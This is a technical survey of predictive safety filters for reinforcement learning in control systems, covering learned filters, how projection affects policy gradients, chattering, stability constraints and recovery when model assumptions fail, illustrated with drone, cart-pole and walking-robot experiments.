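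UPSi also enlarges its terminal safe set by adding the tubes of successful plans. The implementation stores the starting points of these plans, discards outliers and fits a polytope or an ellipsoid to the rest. Wabersich and Zeilinger could safely fill in the states between old plans because their system was linear. With nonlinear dynamics, a state between two safe ones may be unsafe. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer has to check by hand that the fitted set is conservative enough.

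### What the experiments tested

One experiment tested the tube calculation on a simulated cart with a pole. The experimenters trained five networks on 30,000 runs, assumed the constants were known, and stayed where the model was accurate. The predicted ellipsoids contained all of 100,000 simulated trajectories. This result supports the calculation, but the experiment did not test what happens when the networks are wrong.

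The learning experiments used a simpler filter, and Frauenknecht and colleagues state that the changes break the formal guarantees:

- The tube adds variances instead of worst-case errors and ignores the error of the linear approximation. With F = 1 and noise of up to 0.05 per step, worst-case errors add up to 0.45 over nine steps, but this method gives only √9 × 0.05 = 0.15.
- Only the centre of the tube has to lie in the certain set.
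- The plan includes no feedback corrections.
- The optimiser may break a constraint in exchange for a large penalty.
- If the filter finds no new plan and the old one has run out, it applies the learning input unchanged, because the terminal controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

For the drone, the tube at each step contained only 40% of the distribution the networks predicted, compared with 70% for the pendulum and 95% for the cart.

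The pendulum had to swing up without entering a forbidden range of angles, and the cart had to move one metre while keeping its pole within 24° of upright. The drone, with twelve state variables, had to climb half a metre with roll and pitch below 10°. The experimenters compared UPSi with X-MPSC and with two unfiltered learners, MBPO and soft actor-critic, using eight random seeds for each.

UPSi earned about as much reward as all the other methods and had fewer violations during learning than X-MPSC, especially on the cart and the drone, though it did not prevent all of them. The table compares the two filters, with ranges from the lowest to the highest average over the seeds.

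| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with no valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps with no valid plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Interventions after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Interventions after training, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Time per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.1 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
| Time per plan, X-MPSC | 0.2–1.0 s | 0.4–9 s | 5–37 s |

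UPSi intervened more often than the other filter and also found a valid plan more often. It changed almost every input, but many of the changes may have been tiny, since the drone still performed well. However, a real drone could not wait ten seconds for each command. The two filters also used different optimisation software, so their times are not directly comparable.

### Learning the way back

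Neural networks can also replace the slow search for a backup plan. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes known dynamics and disturbance bounds. It divides the largest possible safe set into a small target set, where a given controller is safe, and the states from which some policy can reach the target set without breaking a constraint.

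Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x satisfies the constraints, and l(x) ≤ 0 that it lies in the target set. The *reach-avoid value* of a state then satisfies

V(x) = max{h(x), min{l(x), min over u of max over d of V(x′)}},

where x′ is the next state after input u and disturbance d. A state with V(x) ≤ 0 is either in the target set already or can reach it safely whatever the disturbance does. One network learns inputs that lower V, a second learns disturbances that raise it, and a third estimates V. The exact version of this procedure provably converges, but it requires a calculation at every state. The networks only approximate it and have no guarantee.

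The filter restores the guarantee by checking each learning input during operation. It simulates applying the input and then following the learned policy, without disturbances. It then uses system level synthesis, as in Leeman and colleagues' filter, to find feedback corrections and a bound on the worst outcome. If the bound shows that the system will reach the target safely, the filter applies the learning input unchanged. Otherwise it falls back on the last trajectory that passed the check, as SafeMPC does.

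The learned policy has already fixed the trajectory, which leaves only the corrections to optimise. This makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it reliably. As with Bastani's recovery policy, a badly trained network only makes the filter reject more inputs. Training is offline, and if it runs in simulation, violations do no damage.

On a simulated pendulum, the region that passed the check was close to the largest possible safe set. A policy trained only to reach the target quickly gave a much smaller region. Each check took 0.14 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for a robust MPC method that also optimised the trajectory. The pendulum's control step was 0.05 seconds, so neither method could have run in real time on that computer. Li and colleagues did not train an agent with the filter in place.

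### Learning the filter's constraints without a model

The quadratic program in a linear predictive filter chooses a list of planned inputs y subject to

H·y + W·x + b ≥ 0.

Normally an engineer computes H, W and b from the dynamics and the constraints. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead learn them by trial and error, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their filter runs a fixed number of steps of an optimisation algorithm, typically ten, and treats each step as a layer of a neural network. Training penalises constraint violations and large changes to the proposed input, and rewards the filter for leaving inputs nearly unchanged.

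The filter learns about danger from violations, as an ordinary agent does. Once trained, it can protect another controller, but it offers no protection during its own training. If violations could damage the machine, the filter would have to be trained in a simulator, which still requires a model.

Yin and colleagues also provide a test for the finished filter. It checks whether any state in a proposed safe set, combined with any proposed input, could lead to a next state outside the set. If a computer can prove that this is impossible, the set is invariant. The test requires linear dynamics without disturbances, an optimisation algorithm that runs until it converges, and the system matrices A and B, which the training did not use. It also skips states where the learned inequalities have no solution, so an engineer would have to rule those out separately.

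The paper's benchmark results are measured violation rates, with no computed certificate. In one test, a controller had to balance a pole on a cart while strong noise disturbed its commands. A constraint was violated in 85% of steps without a filter and in 9.6% with an ordinary neural network as the filter. The learned quadratic program had no violations in 100 episodes, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such episodes would contain one. It also needed about 36 times less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter.

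The conventional filter failed to find a solution in this test. It used a linear approximation of the cart, but it also failed on a double integrator, for which its model was exact. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to its short planning horizon. Requiring each plan to end in an invariant safe set prevents such failures when the model is exact and the first optimization problem has a solution, so the comparison provides little evidence about a properly designed predictive filter.

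### Training the filter inside a learned model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that learns an ensemble model from recorded data and then trains a filter entirely on trajectories simulated with that model, so the filter doesn't have to learn through real accidents. Leaving the certain set counts as a failure, as does breaking a constraint. Once the filter performs well enough in simulation, it guards a second policy that learns the task in the real environment. The new data improve the model, and the cycle repeats with a new filter.

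At each state, the filter divides the possible inputs into an allowed part and a forbidden part with a flat boundary, described by a vector v of length below 1. The vector points towards the allowed inputs, and a longer v forbids more inputs. For a single input u between −1 and 1, the filter allows u ≥ 2v − 1 if v is positive, so it allows inputs of at least 0.5 when v = 0.75 and at least −0.8 when v = 0.1. If the proposed input is forbidden, the filter applies the nearest allowed one.

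The filter receives a reward of 1 for every safe and certain step and a large penalty for leaving that region. A small penalty on the length of v discourages needless restrictions. Eisele and colleagues prove that the filter's expected total reward gives a lower bound on its average time to failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 90 implies an average of at least 298 steps. However, the algorithm has only a learned estimate of this value, and a long average time still allows some early failures. Filter training stops when the simulated trajectories stop getting longer, whether or not they have reached a required level of safety.

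The experiments tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart with a pole, where the cart had to stop near the end of its track, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables and six inputs. On the cart, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten seeds. On both tasks, it reduced failures by at least a factor of 100 compared with the baselines. It earned the most reward of the safe learning methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker. An unfiltered model-based learner earned more on both.

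These counts exclude the initial data, which was 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker. The experimenters collected this data without safety constraints, replacing every second input with a random one. They gave the baselines the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair. But anyone repeating the experiment on a real walking robot would need a safe way to get those four million steps.

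### Proofs and measured violation rates

| Filter | Kind of result | What it depends on | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-MPSC | Measured | Similar tasks and data | Some; none with a rough physical model |
| UPSi in theory | Conditional proof, with the gaps above | Calibrated networks, known constants | None if the assumptions hold |
| UPSi as tested | Measured | Similar tasks and data | Some |
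| Li and colleagues | Proof | Known dynamics and disturbance bounds | Only in offline training |
| Yin and colleagues | Measured; certificate possible | Known linear dynamics for the certificate | Yes, as a training signal |
| Dyna-SAuR | Measured | Accurate model in the certain set | At most one per seed on the cart, after initial data collection |

Of the filters in the table, only the one by Li and colleagues has a safety proof that does not depend on what a network has learned, because that filter checks every input against a known model. The others need evidence that their networks are accurate where safety depends on them.

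Eisele and colleagues checked this for the cart by comparing the predictions of models from the first five rounds of one training run with the simulator, at about 420,000 combinations of state and input per model. Every combination in the certain set had an error below 0.01, and many outside it were accurate too, so the set was conservative. But the check covered only two two-dimensional slices of the four-dimensional state space. In one, the pole was upright and still, and in the other, the cart was at rest in the centre, so neither included a fast-moving cart with a tilted pole. The check also measured only single-step errors, which can accumulate along a plan.

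On a real machine, an engineer could not set the state freely and would have to check the predictions against measurements not used in training. This check gives little evidence of how accurate the predictions are in states the machine has not yet visited, and exploration is meant to take the machine into such states.

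## How does filtering affect what the agent learns?

The safety proofs for robust MPC filters hold for any learning input, so an engineer can attach a filter to any learning algorithm without changing the algorithm. But safety does not guarantee that the algorithm will still learn a good policy, because the machine may receive a different input from the one the agent proposed.

### Treating the filter as part of the environment

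In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved a strong version of the claim that filtering does no harm. They treat the filter and the machine as a single environment. The agent proposes an input, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the agent observes the resulting state and reward. This is an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here.

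Their theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which replaces an input only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and always replaces such an input with one that cannot. The filter never alters the inputs of a safe policy, so every safe policy remains available to the agent. The inputs that reach the machine are also safe whatever policy the agent learns. The best reward with the filter therefore equals the best reward of any safe policy. The filter has to stay in place after training because the inputs the agent proposes may still be unsafe.

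Predictive filters are rarely perfect. In the earlier scalar example, the filter with a three-step horizon rejected the safe input 0.4 at x = 0.5. An agent trained with that filter can do no better than the best behaviour the filter permits. The theorem also requires the filter to respond the same way whenever the state and the proposal are the same. A filter that follows stored plans or enlarges its terminal set doesn't meet this requirement, because its response also depends on its history. Eisele and colleagues' learned filter changes whenever their model improves, and they retrain the task policy from scratch each time to avoid poor local optima.

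Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car. One task was to reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls, and the other was to drive fast around a circle inside a walled square. One of their filters was a version of Bastani's shield in which a learned fallback policy had to bring the car safely to a stop. With this filter, the agent had no violations in five training runs per task. The agent matched or exceeded the final reward of two unfiltered algorithms, and it learned faster on the circle task, where driving fast without a filter often leads into a wall. The violation counts exclude the fallback policy's earlier training, which took place in a simulator.

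### When the nearest safe input is a bad choice

Koller and colleagues give a small example in which a filter ruins performance. The state x is an integer, and each input moves it by −1, 0 or +1. State −1 has a cost of −2, state +1 has a cost of −1, and all other states have a cost of 0. State −1 has the lowest cost, but the constraints forbid negative states. When a learner at state 0 proposes the input −1, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe input, 0, and the system stays where it is. This repeats at every later step, although a single input of +1 would have reached the best safe state.

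The filter in this example is perfect, but the result does not contradict the theorem, because the learner chooses its inputs as if the filter did not exist. An agent that learned from the filtered system and tried both inputs would find that proposing −1 achieves nothing and that proposing +1 lowers the cost. Koller and colleagues avoid the problem by planning for safety and performance together.

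Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, analysed how filtering affects learning in general systems. Their filter uses *projection*, which replaces an unsafe input with the nearest safe one. Their first case is Q-learning, in which the agent estimates Q(x, u), the total future cost of applying input u in state x and acting optimally afterwards, and picks the input with the lowest Q. If that input is safe, projection leaves it unchanged and the policy is optimal. Otherwise, projection may not choose the best safe input, because it selects the nearest one.

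For instance, suppose a robot has two wheels with speeds a and b, and in some state

Q = (a − 2)² + (b − a)².

The best input is a = b = 2, which drives the robot straight ahead at speed 2. If safety requires a ≤ 1, projection gives a = 1 and b = 2, which makes the robot turn and has a cost of 2. The best safe input is a = b = 1, with a cost of 1. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend minimising Q directly over the safe inputs. This also avoids relying on Q outside the safe set, where the agent has no data and the estimated minimum may be meaningless.

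Their second case is *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves performance. Here the agent can keep the projection if it calculates the gradient correctly. In the robot example, the applied input is (1, 2), where the slopes of Q are −4 for a and 2 for b. Raising a appears to lower the cost, but the filter holds a at 1 whatever the agent proposes. The correct gradient therefore sets the slope for a to zero and keeps the slope for b. The agent then lowers b to 1, which gives the best safe input. Without the correction, the agent keeps raising its proposal for a to no effect, and if the same network weights determine both speeds, the false slope also distorts b.

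For safe sets with flat sides, the correction multiplies the slopes by a matrix NNᵀ. The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions in which the active constraints still allow movement.

A policy that draws its inputs at random needs a different rule for computing the gradient. Projection moves many proposed inputs onto the boundary of the safe set, so the applied inputs no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still correct if the algorithm combines the probability of the *proposed* input with the estimated benefit of the *applied* one. The result also holds for filters based on robust MPC, as long as any extra terms in the filter's objective do not depend on the policy's parameters.

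### Many proposals, one applied input

A correct gradient can still be uninformative. With a four-step horizon, the scalar filter at x = 0.5 turns every proposal between 0.4 and 0.5 into 0.4. Suppose the best input is 0.2 and the agent proposes 0.5. If it tries 0.45 instead, it observes the same next state and reward. The agent has no evidence that a smaller input would be better until it happens to try one below 0.4.

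Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). They study actor-critic algorithms. The *critic* is a learned estimate of the total future reward after a given state and input, and the *actor* is the policy, which the algorithm adjusts towards inputs with higher estimates. The engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last layer of the policy. Both designs have the same optimal value, but aliasing affects them differently.

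When the filter belongs to the environment, a perfect critic gives the proposals 0.45 and 0.5 the same value, so the policy receives no signal. A real critic is approximate and usually has some slope there, which may help by chance. When the filter belongs to the policy, the algorithm differentiates through it, and the derivative of the applied input with respect to the proposal is exactly zero. With several inputs, the gradient loses only the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but it loses more directions at a corner, where several constraints meet. The two designs produce identical updates in algorithms that use stochastic policies and a critic that depends only on the state.

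There are several ways to restore the missing signal.

- **Record the applied input.** An algorithm that can learn from another policy's data can store 0.4 instead of 0.5. The data then describe the machine correctly. But the critic receives no data about inputs above 0.4 and may overestimate them, so the agent may continue to propose them. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's data have to store the proposal.
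- **Penalise interventions.** The algorithm subtracts w·‖u − u′‖² from the reward, where u is the proposal and u′ the applied input. A proposal of 0.5 now costs 0.01w and one of 0.45 costs 0.0025w, so the agent has a reason to propose less.
- **Add a term to the policy's training loss.** This term pulls each proposal directly towards the applied input. The pull disappears at the boundary of the safe set, so the policy may stop there even if the best input lies further inside. It also ignores the later interventions that an input may cause.
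- **Train a second critic for penalties.** Markgraf and colleagues propose this for filters inside the policy. The second critic estimates the total of all future penalties, and in their illustration it drew the policy into the interior of the safe set.

Penalties for filter interventions need not change the best behaviour, because the agent can always propose the action the filter would have applied and get the same reward without a penalty. In practice, a large penalty weight can still make the agent overly cautious, because random exploration near a limit also triggers penalties.

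Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs in simulation on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With a deterministic policy and no remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked better than differentiating through it on every task except the pendulum, where differentiating had a slight advantage. Several runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge. With an added loss or a penalty critic, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the penalised environment on every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These comparisons use the best of four weights for each remedy. The weight can matter a great deal, since large penalties sharply reduced performance on the pendulum.

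### Training a drone with its filter

An engineer could avoid these complications by training without a filter and adding one afterwards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the drawbacks of this approach. The experiments used a robust MPC filter and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The drone had to follow a figure of eight within five seconds, and perfect tracking would give a return of 250. In filtered training, the filter corrected every input, the reward included a penalty α·‖u − u′‖², and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a plan. The unfiltered agents received a penalty β for each constraint violation.

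The table gives averages over five training runs, with each final policy tested from 100 starting states. A lower rate of input change means smoother control.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of input change with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Unfiltered, β = 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
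| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 199 | 207 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter after training lowered the return of every agent trained without it. Filtered training gave the highest final return, but only about 2% above the best unfiltered agent, much less than the variation between tests. Filtering had a larger benefit during training, where the fastest unfiltered agent needed 1.8 times as many interactions as the fastest filtered one to pass a return of 200. However, each training step took about five times as long with the filter, so it mainly saves interactions with the machine rather than computing time.

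The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the position limits, so an unfiltered agent had an incentive to violate them. The filtered agents still had a few violations because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed a constraint, with a large penalty, when it could find no other solution. No violations occurred in the final tests with the filter.

Agents trained with a small penalty came to depend on the filter, and their return collapsed when the experimenters removed it. Agents trained with a penalty of α = 10 kept their return without the filter, but even they violated constraints.

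The experimenters also flew a real Crazyflie with policies trained in a simulator, so this tested deployment, not learning on hardware. Out of a possible return of 375, the agent trained without a filter or penalties achieved 264, the unfiltered agent with β = 1 achieved 312, and the filtered agent with α = 1 achieved 316. The unfiltered agent with β = 1 flew more smoothly than any of the filtered agents.

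### Drawing proposals towards filtered inputs

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) apply the added-loss remedy to a simulated four-legged robot. Because a walking robot may stumble several steps before it falls, they train an ensemble of networks to predict whether it will stay up for the next H steps. The training data must include falls, so a simulator is the natural place to collect them.

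The filter requires that the predicted safety not drop too quickly. It approximates this requirement by one linear inequality, aᵀu ≥ c, where a is the direction in which the input raises the predicted safety fastest. The corrected input has a simple formula:

u′ = u + max(0, c − aᵀu) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ) · a.

Here σ measures the disagreement within the ensemble, and λ is the penalty for leaving part of the requirement unmet. With ‖a‖ = 1, λ = 1 and a shortfall of 0.2, the filter changes the input by 0.2 when σ = 0 but by only 0.1 when σ = 1. Greater uncertainty therefore weakens this filter's correction, whereas it makes a robust filter more cautious. Ju and colleagues partly compensate by basing the safety estimate on the networks with the most pessimistic outputs.

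During training, an *anticipation loss* penalizes the squared distance between the policy's average proposal and the filtered input. This reduces interventions and keeps corrections small. Small corrections also improve accuracy, because the linear inequality is reliable only near the original proposal.

Ju and colleagues tested the robot with random errors in its commands and with sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Their method succeeded more often than PPO alone or PPO with a learned filter that looked only one step ahead. A half-second horizon worked best. Doubling it made the networks harder to train and the filter overcautious. The main experiments compare complete systems, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the anticipation loss.

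### Chattering

A learner that keeps pushing towards a constraint can cause *chattering*, in which the applied input switches rapidly as the filter repeatedly stops the learner and lets it continue. Chattering wastes energy and wears out motors.

Suppose a car starts at rest 10 metres from a wall. At each step it moves forward by its current speed, in metres per step, and can then change that speed by at most 1. The learner always proposes +1. A shield that can only accept the proposal or brake fully produces the inputs

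+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1.

The car stops a metre from the wall, lurches forward and stops again. With a filter that chooses the nearest safe input, the inputs are +1, +1, +1, −0.67, −1, −1, −0.33, so the car brakes only once. But this smoothness depends on an exact model. A robust filter brakes early enough for the worst disturbance. If the actual disturbance is milder, the car has room to spare, so the filter lets the learner accelerate and soon has to brake again.

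In 2023, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues introduced a *multi-step filter* to reduce chattering. An ordinary filter minimises only the change to the current input. The multi-step filter minimises

Σ w(j)·‖π(zⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0, …, M − 1,

where zⱼ is a planned state, uⱼ the planned input and π(zⱼ) an estimate of what the learner would propose there. Squaring favours several small corrections over one large one. With equal weights, a single change of 1 costs 1, while two changes of 0.5 cost only 0.5 together. The filter therefore tends to start braking earlier and more gently.

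In the 2024 drone experiments, M = 2 reduced chattering for every agent with little extra computation. The experimenters trained with M = 1 and used M = 2 only for the final tests. A multi-step filter may change an input that is already safe, so it is not perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense. Its response also depends on the learner's current policy, so if it were active during training, every policy update would also change the environment.

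Penalising interventions reduces chattering because the agent learns to stop pushing against the limit. In the simulated flights, raising α from 0.1 to 10 cut the rate of input change from 9.4 to 3.8 and lowered the return by less than 1%.

### Safe behaviour that never settles

A filter can satisfy every constraint forever without bringing the system to its target. Consider the scalar system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), without disturbances, where |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5 and the target is 0. If the learner proposes u = 0 at x = 0.9, the filter finds a plan that stays at 0.9 for one step and then returns to 0. It applies only the first input and makes the same plan again at the next step, so the system stays at 0.9 even though every plan ends at the target.

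Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add one constraint to the filter's planning problem. They assign each plan a cost

J = Σ ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + V_f(x_N),

where ℓ grows with the distance from the target and V_f accounts for the time after the plan ends. The filter may use only plans whose cost is below a bound. If the current plan has cost V, the next bound is at most V − ζ·ℓ(x, u), where the designer chooses ζ between 0 and 1. With a suitable terminal set and V_f, the problem remains recursively feasible as long as the bound does not fall too fast.

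In the example, let ℓ = x², ζ = 0.5 and the horizon be three steps, with every plan ending at 0. The plan through 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0 has a cost of 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.16 = 1.78. If the first bound is 2, the filter accepts the learner's proposal to stay at 0.9. The next bound is at most 1.78 − 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 1.38. A plan that stays at 0.9 for another step would exceed this bound, so the filter has to move the system to 0.72 or below.

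The cost falls by at least ζ·x² at every step and can never become negative. The sum of x² over the whole run is therefore at most 1.78/0.5 = 3.56, which forces x towards zero whatever the learner proposes. The learner still has considerable freedom, since the system could remain 0.1 or more from zero for up to 356 steps. A larger ζ would bring it back sooner.

Milios and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. Under *bounded convergence*, the system stays within a distance that depends on where it started and eventually approaches the target. It may pass through the target and leave again if the current plan's cost still allows it. This suits data collection because the system can explore during each run and then end where the next one starts, which could save an operator from resetting the machine. *Uniform asymptotic stability* also requires the system to stay at the target once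 it arrives, which is more appropriate for a finished product such as a lane-keeping assistant. The basic theorem assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

The bound in the stability constraint changes over time, so the filter may accept an input on one visit to a state and reject the same input on the next. An agent that observes only the state cannot predict this. Adding the current bound to its observations would make the filter's response more predictable.

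## What happens when the filter's assumptions fail?

The stability theorem of Milios and colleagues assumes an exact model. *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (2024) proves a similar result for every disturbance in a set that the engineer fixes in advance. But real disturbances can fall outside the set, and then the proof no longer applies. The safety proofs for robust MPC filters have the same weakness.

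Most of those proofs use the same induction: a plan exists at the start, the rest of it still works after each input is applied, and the terminal controller takes over where the plan ends. A wrong assumption can break any of these steps.

### No plan from the current state

If the system starts in a state from which no plan exists, the induction has no base case. A disturbance above the assumed bound breaks a later step, because the real state leaves the tube and the rest of the old plan is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

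Both can happen in the earlier scalar system, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 0.1. At x = 0.5, a filter with a four-step horizon lets the learner apply 0.4. If the disturbance is then 0.15, the state jumps to 1.05. A plan must start within 0.1 of the measured state, and no planned state may exceed 0.9, so the filter finds no new plan. If the old plan's next input is −0.4, adding −0.15 to correct the error gives −0.55, which exceeds the input limit. An input of −0.5 would still have brought the state back to between 0.45 and 0.65, provided the next disturbance stayed within its bound.

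Engineers often deal with this by *softening* the state limits, which lets a plan exceed them but adds a penalty when it does. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did so in their drone experiments. A softened problem always has a solution, but the solution need not lead back to states where the original filter works. Suppose a gust blows a drone across a narrow no-fly strip, and the terminal safe set is on the other side. Whenever the drone crosses back, it exceeds a limit by 0.2 for one step. A plan that waits two steps before crossing therefore incurs the same penalty as one that crosses at once. The filter can choose the waiting plan again at every step, so the drone may never cross.

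### Predictive control barrier functions

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) solve two problems at each step. The first finds the smallest relaxation of the limits that makes a plan possible, regardless of the learning input. The second finds the input closest to the learning input under exactly that relaxation.

Write the state limits as c(x) ≤ 0. The first problem chooses planned inputs and relaxations ξᵢ ≥ 0, called *slacks*, to minimise

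h(x) = α·ξ_N + Σ ‖ξᵢ‖, for i = 0, …, N − 1,

subject to

c(xᵢ) ≤ −Δᵢ + ξᵢ and h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N.

The function h_f is at most zero in the terminal safe set and positive outside it. The input limits stay fixed because the motors cannot exceed them. The margins Δᵢ start at zero and grow along the plan, so exceeding a limit later carries a larger penalty than exceeding it sooner. If Δᵢ = 0.01i, the penalty for crossing the strip is 0.21 at the next step and 0.23 two steps after that, so the drone crosses as soon as it can. These margins differ from those in robust constraint tightening, which allow for disturbances.

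This example uses the scalar system without disturbances, with a three-step horizon, Δᵢ = 0.02i and a terminal set of |x| ≤ 0.5. An unexpected push has moved the state to 1.8, and the learner keeps proposing an input of +0.5.

| State | Slacks at steps 0, 1 and 2 | h(x) | Applied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 0.80, 0.32, 0 | 1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1.30 | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| 0.98 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

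The smallest relaxation allows only full braking at 1.8. At 1.3, the learner already has some influence, because any input of −0.32 or below makes the next state acceptable.

The plan may also be too short to reach the terminal set, in which case ξ_N is positive. Recovery then depends on h_f, which must be a *control barrier function* on a region larger than the terminal set, meaning that at every state in that region but outside the terminal set, some permitted input lowers h_f. Low values of h_f are safe, the reverse of the earlier convention for b. The weight α must be large enough for this decrease to outweigh any slack that the extra step adds.

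Under these conditions, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that h is itself a control barrier function. Whatever the learner proposes, h falls at every step until it reaches zero, so the system converges to a set of states from which the original filter can find a plan. The proof covers every starting state with h(x) ≤ α·γ, where γ is a level of h_f up to which the terminal controller is known to make progress. A larger α extends the guarantee to worse violations, though if α is too large, the numbers become too extreme for the software to handle.

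The theorem assumes an exact model and no further disturbances during recovery. Convergence is asymptotic, so the theorem doesn't bound how long the system takes to return within the limits. Recovery can't prevent a collision if the limit marks a wall, because the car has already hit the wall by the time it violates the limit. It is most useful for limits with a safety margin beyond them, such as a lane marking or a recommended temperature.

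Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated an unstable linear system with two state variables, starting it at the boundary of the region that the theorem covers, and every trajectory recovered. A simulated car that planned 2.5 seconds ahead also recovered after starting far outside its lane.

Minimising the total slack can lead to a larger peak violation. Exceeding a limit by 0.1 for five steps gives a total of 0.5, so the method would choose a plan that exceeds it once by 0.4 instead. This is the wrong choice for a force that could break a joint, because the peak matters more than the total. When no safe input exists, the learned filter in *FAITH* (2026) tries to minimise the predicted peak harm, though without a proof of recovery.

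The function h may also help the learner. The previous section described penalties on the size of an intervention, but Wabersich and Zeilinger object that this size typically jumps from state to state and is a poor measure of how dangerous the proposed input is. They suggest instead using the value of h at the state the input would lead to as the training signal, because this value changes continuously and measures the coming violation directly.

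### A wrong terminal safe set

Relaxing the constraints does not help if the terminal safe set contains states from which its controller fails. The earlier example assumed that a car travelling at 30 km/h can always stop within 20 metres, but on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.15 it needs about 24 metres. The filter still finds plans that end at 30 km/h, 20 metres from an obstacle, without using any slack, and all of them lead to a crash.

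This error invalidates the final step of the induction and can stay hidden for a long time. As long as the filter keeps finding new plans, it never follows one to its end, so the terminal controller goes untested.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's design procedure starts from a linear controller and an ellipsoidal set, then has a computer search for a state in the set from which the system would leave the set under that controller. If the search finds one, the engineer shrinks the set and searches again. With nonlinear dynamics, the search may miss the worst state. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest running it from many random starting points, which makes a mistake unlikely but not impossible. The search also uses the model, so it would not reveal the ice.

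### A state measured with error

The filters so far assume exact state measurements. If a sensor reads 0.5 when the scalar system is at 0.55, the four-step filter plans from the wrong state and applies 0.4. A permitted disturbance of 0.1 then takes the state to 1.05.

Many machines cannot measure their whole state at all. A position sensor does not measure speed, so an *observer* has to estimate it from the model and past measurements. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine an observer with a predictive filter. Their filter keeps track of two error bounds: e limits the gap between the true state and the estimate, and s limits the gap between the estimate and the plan. Along a plan, they follow

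eᵢ₊₁ = ρₑ·eᵢ + a·w̄,

sᵢ₊₁ = ρₛ·sᵢ + b·eᵢ + c·w̄,

where w̄ bounds both the disturbance and the sensor noise. The factors ρₑ and ρₛ lie between 0 and 1 and describe how fast the observer and the controller reduce old errors.

Estimation error widens the tube through the term b·eᵢ, because each new measurement corrects the estimate and moves it away from the plan. In the simulated example of Brunke and colleagues, b was 1.04 and ρₛ was 0.78, so a constant estimation error could increase s by as much as 1.04/(1 − 0.78) ≈ 4.7 times the error.

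For the scalar system, suppose the sensor error is at most 0.05 and the observer predicts the current state from the previous measurement and input. Its estimate can be wrong by the sensor error plus one disturbance, so e = 0.15. With the gain K = −1, the next estimate differs from the plan by at most the old estimation error plus the new sensor error, so s = 0.2. The corrections can therefore use 0.2 of the input range, and the true state may be up to e + s = 0.35 from the plan.

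| | State known exactly | State estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the planned state | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Limit on the planned input | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A sensor error of 0.05 has more than tripled the width of the tube. Part of the increase comes from conservatism in the method, because the same error contributes to both bounds. In this example the true state is never more than 0.25 from the plan.

Brunke and colleagues tighten the bound on the estimation error by computing it in three ways and using the smallest result. The first uses the formula above, the second also uses how well the latest measurement matched its prediction, and the third refits the last few measurements together. When the filter finds no full-length plan, it tries shorter ones, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter does.

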